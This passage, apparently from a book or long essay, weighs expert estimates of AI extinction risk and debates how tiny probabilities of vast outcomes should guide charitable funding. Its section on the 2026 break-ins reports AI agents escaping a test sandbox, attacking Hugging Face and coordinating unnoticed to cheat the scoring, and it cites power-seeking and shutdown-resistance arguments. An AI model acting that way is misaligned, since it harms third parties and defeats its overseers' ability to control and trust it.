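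Anybody can claim a 10% probability for gerbils. Price answers by asking how much the people making the claim know. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers who had designed its booster seals warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. Price admits that expertise is less clear-cut for AI. The shuttle engineers knew a good deal about how rubber behaves in the cold, but nobody has studied a machine that permanently escaped human control.

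His better argument is that sceptics should allow for being wrong. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that the chance of extinction by AI is one in a billion, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the people who say 5% are right. Her overall probability is then about 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is mistaken. If she is 99.999% sure, it is still about one in two million. This argument doesn't raise the probability for the gerbils, because no informed group of people puts it at 5%.

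The mathematician Olle Häggström rejected Pascalian reasoning outright. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) defended the case for AI risk against two philosophers who thought a superintelligent machine would reflect on a murderous goal and drop it. He granted that they would be right if objective moral truths exist and any sufficiently clever machine would discover and obey them. He concluded that the case for AI risk still holds, because this possibility lowers the risk but does not eliminate it.

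That conclusion fails the gerbil test, because the risk from gerbils is also above zero. Häggström evidently saw this difficulty, since he explained in a footnote that he was not making "Pascal's Wager-type arguments" and that his own probability for an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years was similar to Ord's 10%. The paper does not justify this estimate, because he gave his reasons in a separate book.

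### What the experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

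*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a survey question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording is from the 2023 round, when the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In the newer round, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The question has no deadline, and it covers more than death. Multiplying 10% by the number of people alive would overstate the expected deaths, because a future in which all eight billion live comfortably but under the permanent control of machines would also count.

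The answers also varied widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. But the field does seem to agree that the probability is far higher than the numbers in Pinker's objection, since at least three-quarters of those who answered put it at 1% or higher.

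The response rate was 10%, and worried researchers may have been keener to reply. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, the mean would still be nearly 2%, although the median would fall to zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the sample may instead over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Portfolio also notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

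The wording of a survey question can affect the answers even more than the choice of respondents. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, they gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation would be automated, which sounds almost the same, the date was 2098, 56 years later. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had already criticised the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 round. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replied to critics that misconceptions had led people to underestimate the method's robustness, but a sound sampling method can't show which of two wordings is right.

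People who choose to join the debate tend to give much higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, said on social media that he puts the chance of extinction by AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that, in interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. It also reports Palisade's admission that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that the sample is unrepresentative. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken.

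Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked experts about a different outcome. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, so a disaster that killed a billion people would count even though humanity would survive it. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

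The institute also surveys "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. In 2026, however, superforecasters gave a higher chance than experts, 70% compared with 62%, that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The two groups seem to disagree mostly about how likely a bad accident is to lead to human extinction.

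| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
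| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

Even the lowest figure in the table implies about 31 million expected deaths among 8.2 billion people, so the risk looks large on all five estimates without counting 10¹⁶ future lives. A critic can reject all five, but then the dispute is over whether the people who gave them know what they are talking about.

How much people worry about a risk doesn't always match how probable they think it is. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A homeowner can think there is a 1% chance that her house will burn down and still worry more about the mortgage. Nor can you infer a probability from the policies that researchers support. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*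 (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but some of them could want this because of its effect on jobs.

### AI beside asteroids, disease, war and climate

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* has the best-known attempt to put the main existential risks on one scale. The table gives his estimates for the next hundred years, taken from the wiki page *Toby Ord*, along with the changes he described in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024.

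| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe, 2020 | Change by early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Mixed |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

Ord lowered the climate risk because the worst cases now look less likely. Emissions are on course for the lower middle of the range that scientists had considered, and scientists have narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He raised the nuclear risk after Russia invaded Ukraine, with the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United States due to expire in 2026. Covid had exposed weak institutions, but scientists had also produced several vaccines within a year. He was encouraged that language models had learned a great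 deal about human values from human writing, but the largest companies on Earth had begun to race one another to develop AI.

Asteroids would be at the bottom of the table. Broad and Metz report that NASA puts the chance of an impact that endangers humanity this century at essentially zero. They also quote Ord's one in 30 as his figure for pandemics in general, but in his table it applies only to engineered pandemics. He estimates that natural pandemics are more than 300 times less likely to end humanity's prospects.

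The evidence behind these rows is very uneven. Astronomers can track asteroids and count craters. Humans have survived disease, volcanoes and every other natural hazard for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower than 1%. No such record exists for engineered pandemics or AI, the two rows with the largest numbers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning to readers that the estimates only aim to show "the right order of magnitude".

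The table counts only the chance that a danger permanently ruins humanity's prospects, so it also doesn't show that AI is a hundred times as important as nuclear war. Ord rated nuclear war low partly because he knew of no scientific account of how present arsenals could kill everyone. If, for illustration, there were a 10% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, that would mean 100 million expected deaths. A one-in-1,000 chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths among people now alive. A funder who used only Ord's column would miss most of the reason to prevent that war.

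### Whether the numbers deserve any weight

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, a fuller version of Pinker's 2018 complaint about stated probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting how many similar drivers crashed, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no theory good enough to calculate from, so estimates rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor thought governments should not restrict people's freedom on that basis, and should prefer policies that make sense whatever the risk turns out to be.

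A good forecasting record gives only limited support to an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a certain kind of disaster at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. If the first is right, you need about 300 separate cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. For extinction from AI, that would require records of about 300 civilisations that built advanced AI, and we have none. Superforecasters earned their reputation on events that happen fairly often, and their skill may not carry over to events that have never happened.

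The alternative is to break the disaster into steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. By 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and will have strong incentives to do so. Building safe ones will be much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive. Some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people, they will succeed in disempowering all of humanity, and this will be an existential catastrophe. When Carlsmith first published the argument in 2021, he assigned each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

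0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Because Carlsmith gives six separate probabilities, his estimate is easier to dispute than a bare 5%. A reader who thinks safe systems will be easier to build than he assumes can change that number and leave the rest alone. But halving all six numbers cuts the answer from 5% to 0.08%, and few people could say with confidence that 0.40 is a better guess than 0.20. Carlsmith later raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%.

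Expert estimates may also be skewed by who chooses to become an expert. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that he was at Oxford when concern about AI extinction took shape there, and that too many people in the field still interpret every event through the same story. If most people who study AI extinction took up the subject because they already feared it, their agreement is weak evidence. Researchers who find the idea silly are also unlikely to spend years estimating its probability.

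The usual reply is that the foundation can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. Price argues that rough, contested probabilities are all anyone has when doing nothing is one of the options. If the foundation declines to estimate and spends its $100 million on bed nets, it has chosen to spend nothing on reducing extinction risk. Counting only people now alive, that decision is right only if the money would have lowered the risk by less than 2.4 in a million, so the foundation is acting as though it had made that estimate.

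This reply is correct, but it proves less than its defenders want. Spending nothing on gerbil defence is also a decision, yet nobody thinks the foundation must therefore commission a gerbil forecast. The reply also doesn't establish which probability the foundation should use. The foundation needs to know whether a grant's benefit falls above or below a threshold, and a wide range of estimates is sometimes enough for that. If the grant would be worth making at both 0.1% and 10%, the foundation doesn't need to settle the disagreement between superforecasters and AI researchers. If the grant is worthwhile only at 10%, a foundation that makes it is relying on the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

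### What the break-ins of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to Smartmania's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

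These events undermine one of Pinker's arguments. In 2020 he said engineers should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything, and he doubted they needed warnings about obvious failures. But the agents attacked another company during a test. The incident also shows that AI agents can pursue a trivial goal by seriously harmful means, and can coordinate in large numbers without the people responsible noticing.

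The Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. Thorstad distinguishes between three claims: that power would help an AI reach its goals, that the AI would therefore seek power, and that it would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control. He compares power to money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank, and even most bank robbers don't want to rule the world. The agents at Hugging Face went well beyond the equivalent of drawing a salary, but they were pursuing a better score, and nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that they were trying to take control of humanity. Broad and Metz note that companies can still shut such systems off, although some experts fear that later ones will resist.

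One of Thorstad's examples looks less reassuring after the attack. He asked a language model whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and its answer was no, for sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer about what it would do is poor evidence of what hundreds of agents will do when optimising for a score.

The less likely such an attack would be if AI were not going to cause extinction, the more it should raise someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone starts at 5%, and thinks the attack had a 90% chance of happening if AI is on course to kill everyone and a 60% chance if it isn't. The attack multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the 5% becomes about 7%. If the second figure is 10% instead, the odds rise ninefold and the 5% becomes 32%. On the same assumptions, a sceptic who starts at one in a million gets to nine in a million at most. It is therefore unsurprising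 that the incident alarmed people who were already worried and left many others unmoved. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported in September that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Russell had expected early warnings, and the attack looks like one. His reassuring 2020 forecast also assumed that people would respond to such warnings, and whether they do depends on what companies and governments do next.

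### From the size of the risk to one's own share

A funder's money buys only a reduction in the risk, which can be tiny even when the risk is large. In the foundation's case, suppose for illustration that the chance of extinction by AI this century is 5%, and that $10 billion of safety work would remove one five-hundredth of that risk.

- The whole programme: 5% ÷ 500 = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000
- A grant of $100 million, which is 1% of the programme: 1 in a million
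- One of the 200 researchers whom the grant pays for: 5 in a billion, or 1 in 200 million

In expectation, the grant saves 8,200 people now alive, and each researcher's work saves 41. Saving 41 lives would be a great achievement for a whole career. But a researcher will almost certainly never know whether she saved anyone, and the chance that her work prevents extinction is smaller than the chance of winning the national lottery in many countries.

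Price and Häggström answered Pinker's objection by saying that the probability of disaster is far from tiny. That answers it for humanity as a whole, but the objection can return for individual contributors, because the foundation's own probability of making a difference is one in a million and the researcher's is 200 times smaller. If people shouldn't let tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous stakes decide what they do, a 5% risk of disaster doesn't by itself make it right for the researcher to do so.

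Voting raises the same difficulty. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues estimated that an American voter in 2008 had, on average, about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the presidential election. That is roughly three times the researcher's chance. If the better candidate would have been worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, the vote had an expected value of $500 to the country, which easily justifies an hour in a queue. Hardly anyone thinks such a voter has been tricked. But many people vote out of duty or habit, so their behaviour doesn't show that they accept the calculation.

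The comparison also overstates the researcher's likely effect. Officials count every vote, so 60 million votes certainly have a large effect between them, and pollsters have a fair idea of how close an election will be. Nobody counts research in this way, and ten thousand researchers could spend their lives on a method that turns out to be useless, in which case none of them would have reduced the risk. The "one five-hundredth" in the example is harder to defend than the 5% risk estimate, because people have at least surveyed experts about the size of the risk. If the risk is still 5% but the right fraction is one in 500,000, the foundation's grant saves eight expected lives instead of 8,200.

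Spreading the programme's benefit evenly across its budget is another simplification. Suppose the first $1 billion does half the good because it pays for the obvious experiments. An early grant of $100 million then lowers the risk by 5 in a million and saves 41,000 expected lives, twice as many as the bed nets. If the last $5 billion does only a tenth of the good, a late grant of the same size saves 1,640 expected lives. The risk is equally large in both cases, so the foundation can't use its size alone to decide whether to make the grant.

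An individual researcher also has to account for who would replace her. If she turns the job down, the laboratory will probably hire the next candidate. If that person would have done 90% as much good, she adds only a tenth of the 41 lives, or about four, by accepting. She could add more if good candidates are scarce.

Some safety work might raise the risk, for instance by making AI more useful and so speeding up the race between companies. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 55% chance that its grant lowers the risk by one in a million and a 45% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is then one in ten million, worth 820 lives, which is a tenth of what it would be if the foundation were certain that the grant lowered the risk.

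Still, a one-in-a-million chance of helping with a 5% risk differs from a one-in-a-million chance that the danger exists at all. If killer gerbils had a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, and $100 million would remove that risk completely, the foundation's first grant would do as much expected good there as in the AI example. But a second grant for gerbil defence would achieve nothing, because the risk would already be gone. In the AI example, a hundred grants of the same size would lower the risk by one in 10,000, if the original guess about the whole programme was right.

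## Deciding whether very small probabilities should count

The foundation's AI grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and each researcher it pays for has a 5-in-a-billion chance. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, each researcher saves 50 million lives in expectation. Pinker suspected that something is wrong with a method that allocates money on the basis of such small chances. Mathematicians have had a similar suspicion since the eighteenth century, when one of them devised a coin-tossing game that prompted it.

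### The St. Petersburg game

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described the problem in a letter in 1713. In the modern version, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The expected winnings are:

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + … = ∞

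So a player who maximises expected winnings should give up her house and savings for one game, even though she has a 97% chance of winning $32 or less. The game is named after the city where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an analysis of it in 1738. Daniel thought any reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

One problem with the St. Petersburg game is that no casino could pay the larger prizes. If the bank held everything the world produced in 2020, about $84 trillion, the game's expected payout would be only about $46. Daniel Bernoulli also argued that an extra ducat is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. By his formula, a millionaire should pay at most about $21 to play.

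That answer fails if the prizes grow fast enough, and it is even less convincing if the prizes are lives. Suppose a benefactor offers to save two people if the first toss lands heads, four if it takes two tosses, and so on, doubling with each extra toss. The millionth person saved has as much to lose as the first, so the foundation can't say that extra lives matter less. By expected value, it should choose one round of this game over saving 20,000 lives with bed nets.

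### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named a related problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. The best-known version is a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to bring back far more money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times the wallet's contents at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of getting 20,000 livres much lower.

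The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. This gives Pascal an expected gain of nearly 100 units of utility. If one happy day is one unit, he must give the mugger about one chance in 10 quadrillion of delivering. Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", so objections to infinite values don't apply.

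An obvious reply is that larger promises are less believable. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal reasons this way about the 20,000 livres and that the mugger doesn't object. If the probability falls faster than the reward grows, no promise is big enough to justify handing over the wallet.

Yudkowsky's post explains why the probability may not fall that fast. Some formal versions of Occam's razor give higher probability to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe, and a short program can describe an enormous number. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. If the extra arrow made the mugger's claim 256 times less probable, the expected value would still be about a billion times higher. With a third arrow, the number becomes a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

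Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the general view behind the mugging. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it roughly as the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite prize is so great that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. Expected value reasoning implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, because one can always increase the prize by a larger factor than one has reduced the probability.

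Pinker's gerbil-worrier argues like the mugger in Pascal's mugging, but asks for brain power instead of money. Whatever probability a sceptic proposes, he can answer with a larger number of descendants. But fanaticism implies only that some prize is large enough to outweigh a tiny probability, and human survival may not be that large. To justify spending on gerbil defence at every probability, he needs a stake that he can increase without limit.

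*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a sequel by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, is closer to the real dispute. The mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal's in a pub and wants a pint. This time he relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday act will affect it. If buying him a pint had one chance in 100 trillion of saving 10¹⁶ lives, it would save 100 lives in expectation.

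### Small trades that end in a wild gamble

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to reject fanaticism, even though it sounds absurd. In the paper's story, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one good for ten years, with a 0.1% chance of failing. You accept, and he keeps making offers on the same terms.

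| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 99.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 997 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ | Vast |

Each trade seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond. You can accept the final ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, a position nearly the same as fanaticism. You can refuse one of the trades, which is timidity, the view that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. Or you can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first, which makes your preferences intransitive. The devil could then lead you through all 50,000 trades and charge you to get your original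 ticket back.

The story is less persuasive about real charity, because its prizes soon exceed the number of lives the universe could hold. If the foundation starts with 20,000 lives and each trade multiplies the prize by ten, the prize passes Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives after 48 trades, when the chance of success is still 95%. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes about 13,800 trades. If the final prize is 10¹⁶ lives, each of those trades can raise the prize by only about 0.2% while lowering its probability by 0.1%, and refusing such a trade doesn't seem especially timid.

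Wilkinson has another argument, which doesn't depend on a long chain. It uses a principle he calls scale independence, which says that the ranking of two options shouldn't change when all their outcomes are multiplied by the same number. If saving 1,000 people for sure is better than a 90% chance of saving 2,000, then saving a million for sure should be better than a 90% chance of saving two million. Suppose the foundation rejects fanaticism and says that no prize with a one-in-a-billion chance is better than saving 20,000 people for sure. If some such prize is better than saving one person for sure, then by scale independence a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize 20,000 times as large is better than saving 20,000 for sure, which the foundation denied. If no such prize is better than saving one person, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities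 where the slightly higher chance of a trivial good is at least as good as the slightly lower chance of an astronomical one.

An opponent can reject scale independence. People often grow more cautious as the stakes rise, and someone who would gamble with ten lives might refuse to gamble with ten million on the same terms. Wilkinson thinks this caution makes sense for money but not for moral value, because each additional life is worth as much as the last. That is true of the value of lives, but it doesn't settle how much risk a foundation may take with them.

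He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism must be false. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a 1% chance of disaster. But they are much weaker evidence about the mugger, because people who wrongly ignore a 1% chance could still be right to ignore a chance of one in 10 quadrillion.

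Fanaticism also has a counterintuitive implication. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and be sure of saving a life, or give it to research on running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. Fanaticism implies that the donor must fund the research even if it has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of working, provided success would be valuable enough, and Wilkinson accepts this conclusion.

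Recklessness also creates problems of consistency. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two separate St. Petersburg games, played for utility instead of dollars. Whatever finite prize you win in one, you would swap it for a chance to play the other. Yet before you play either game, the two are identical, so you have no reason to prefer the second. They also show that a reckless person will normally prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. A civilisation of such people might keep funding research into infinite value instead of building a utopia, even as they grew more certain that the research would fail.

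### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed his own solution to the St. Petersburg game, which was to treat very small probabilities as zero. The French naturalist Buffon later argued that people may ignore anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours, although mortality tables of the time put the chance at 1 in 10,189. Under Buffon's rule, only the first 13 tosses count, and the game is worth $13.

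Two philosophers have revived the idea that people may ignore very small probabilities. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that people have limited time and can't calculate perfectly, so any workable rule must allow a margin of error. He reasoned that if they may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that you live only once, and not long enough for very unlikely outcomes to average out.

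Wilkinson answers that Smith's margin of error can be extended without limit. If the foundation may ignore anything below 1 in 10 million, it must have a margin of error around that figure too, so it may also ignore 2 in 10 million, then 3 in 10 million, and eventually everything. He adds that Smith's preferred version lets the cut-off vary between gambles. If a gamble has a finite number of outcomes, the cut-off can be lower than the probability of the least likely one, so Pascal could still have to hand over his wallet.

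A simple cut-off also gives different answers depending on how you describe the outcomes. In a raffle with 20 million tickets, each ticket has a 1-in-20-million chance of winning. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 10 million must ignore every possible result, although one of them is certain to happen. Beckstead and Thomas suggest lining up the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. This avoids the raffle problem because the many small chances add up.

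But the repaired rule is still very odd near the cut-off. Under it, a chance just above the cut-off of creating one good life is better than a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives, however close the two chances are. The rule also does nothing to limit bets above the cut-off. If the foundation ignores everything below 1 in 100,000, it must still give up any sure good for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize, which Pinker would probably find just as reckless.

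### A programme made of people who don't count

The worst difficulty for a cut-off appears when many people work on the same problem. Suppose the foundation ignores any chance below 1 in 10 million:

- The whole AI programme has a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing extinction, so it counts.
- The $100 million grant has a 1-in-a-million chance, so it counts.
- Each researcher has a 5-in-a-billion chance, so her work doesn't count.

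Yet the programme consists of a hundred such grants, each paying for 200 researchers. If all 20,000 researchers apply the cut-off to themselves, they should all leave for jobs with a more certain benefit, and nobody will be left to run a programme the foundation thinks is worthwhile. If each could save ten lives for certain in another job, they would save 200,000 people in total, whereas the programme would have saved 820,000 in expectation, counting only people now alive.

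The answer also depends on how the foundation divides its funding. A team of 19 researchers falls below the cut-off, while a team of 21 is above it. A single grant of $100 million would count, but none of 200 separate grants of $500,000 would, even though they would pay for the same people to do the same work.

Ordinary safety engineering has the same structure. Suppose an aircraft has 1,000 critical parts, each with a 1-in-20-million chance of failing and causing a crash on any given flight. Nobody thinks a mechanic who checks one of these parts is the victim of a Pascal's mugging. A mechanic who ignored chances below 1 in 10 million wouldn't inspect any of them, even though their combined risk would be about 1 in 20,000 per flight, or 50 crashes in a million flights.

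Wilkinson replies to Monton that we should assess the group's policy instead of each member's act. One person may not live long enough for her gambles to average out, but the state of the world depends on the decisions of countless people, and a policy of taking good long shots can work out well across all of them. He admits that this isn't decisive, because someone might reasonably care about how much good she herself does.

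Assessing the whole policy also distinguishes the risk from AI from the risk from gerbils. If the chance of extinction by gerbils is one in 100 billion, even a worldwide campaign that worked perfectly would have a chance of preventing extinction far below the cut-off, whereas the combined work of AI researchers has a chance above it. A funder could therefore reject the gerbil campaign without concluding that every AI researcher should quit.

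This requires a way to decide who belongs to the group. A gerbil researcher could say that she belongs to a larger effort against every far-fetched catastrophe anyone has imagined. A million separate risks of 1 in 100 billion would add up to 1 in 100,000, which is above the cut-off. The foundation can answer that AI researchers are working on one shared danger, whereas work on gerbils does nothing about evil squirrels, so the larger effort is a million separate programmes. That seems right, but it depends on a judgement about how the work fits together, which the cut-off doesn't provide.

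Even if ignoring very small probabilities is justified, the case for longtermism may survive. According to a forum *Summary* of her paper, the philosopher Petra Kosonen accepts that ignoring them can protect people from Pascal's mugging, but argues that it doesn't defeat the case for caring about the far future. If the relevant chance is that of the whole programme, 1 in 10,000, it is too large for such a cut-off to exclude.

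### A ceiling on value

Another way to stop the mugger is to deny that value can increase without limit. Suppose saving N lives has the value C × N ÷ (N + C), where C is the ceiling. If C is 10 billion, saving 20,000 lives is worth almost exactly 20,000, but saving 10¹⁶ is worth only about 10 billion. The foundation's one-in-a-million project is then worth 10,000, half as much as the bed nets. No project with less than a 2-in-a-million chance of success can be worth more than the bed nets, however many lives the mugger promises to save.

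If the ceiling is a trillion instead, the project is worth a million, fifty times as much as the nets. The foundation has no obvious way to choose between these ceilings, so it now has to argue about the value of C instead of the size of the future. The objection about ancient Egypt from *Beyond Existential Risk* also applies to a ceiling.

Beckstead and Thomas add an objection that involves no tiny probabilities. Suppose ten billion happy years would bring a person extremely close to her ceiling, and she must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her ten billion happy years if she wins and an hour of misery if she loses. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years if she wins and an hour and one second of misery if she loses. The extra years add almost nothing so close to the ceiling, so on this view she should choose the first toss to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

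A rule with a ceiling can still favour some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are all but certain that its past was also wonderful. Its citizens can either give everyone alive a modest benefit or help only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a horrible hidden past is true. If the past was wonderful, the world is already near the ceiling, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. If the conspiracy theory is true, there is still plenty of room for improvement. The rule could therefore favour the small chance of helping a few people over helping everyone, even though the theory is probably false.

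### Doubting the estimate instead of the rule

The foundation could keep using expected value but be more skeptical of the numbers it multiplies. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that donors shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally. They should judge an estimate against what they already know, just as they would conclude that a thermometer was broken if it read 400°C in their living room.

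The same adjustment works for charities. Suppose the foundation's past experience of projects follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then receives an estimate of X, with a standard error of s. Its best guess after combining the two is:

X ÷ (1 + s²)

If the error is always as large as the estimate, an estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. A larger claim therefore ends up with a lower value if the evidence for it is equally poor. This describes well what goes wrong in the mugging, without needing a special rule about small probabilities.

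However, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. On a bell curve, a project 40 standard deviations above the average has a probability below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so hardly any evidence could persuade the foundation that it had found one. But some projects are extraordinary. The campaign that eradicated smallpox cost a few hundred million dollars and ended a disease that had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. A curve that gives extreme successes a higher probability would let the foundation recognise a project like this, but it would also make the foundation easier to persuade with false promises of enormous benefits.

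The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more specific adjustment in 2007, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If one person can decide the fate of N others, almost everyone in that situation is one of the N. The chance that you are the decider should therefore be about 1 in N. If the mugger multiplies the number of victims by a trillion, his story becomes a trillion times less likely, so the expected number of victims stays the same.

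The foundation can apply this to its own project. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, the 8.2 billion people alive now are about one in 1.2 million of them. Dividing the project's 10 billion expected lives by 1.2 million leaves about 8,200, the same number the foundation got when it counted only people now alive, so the bed nets are again the better choice.

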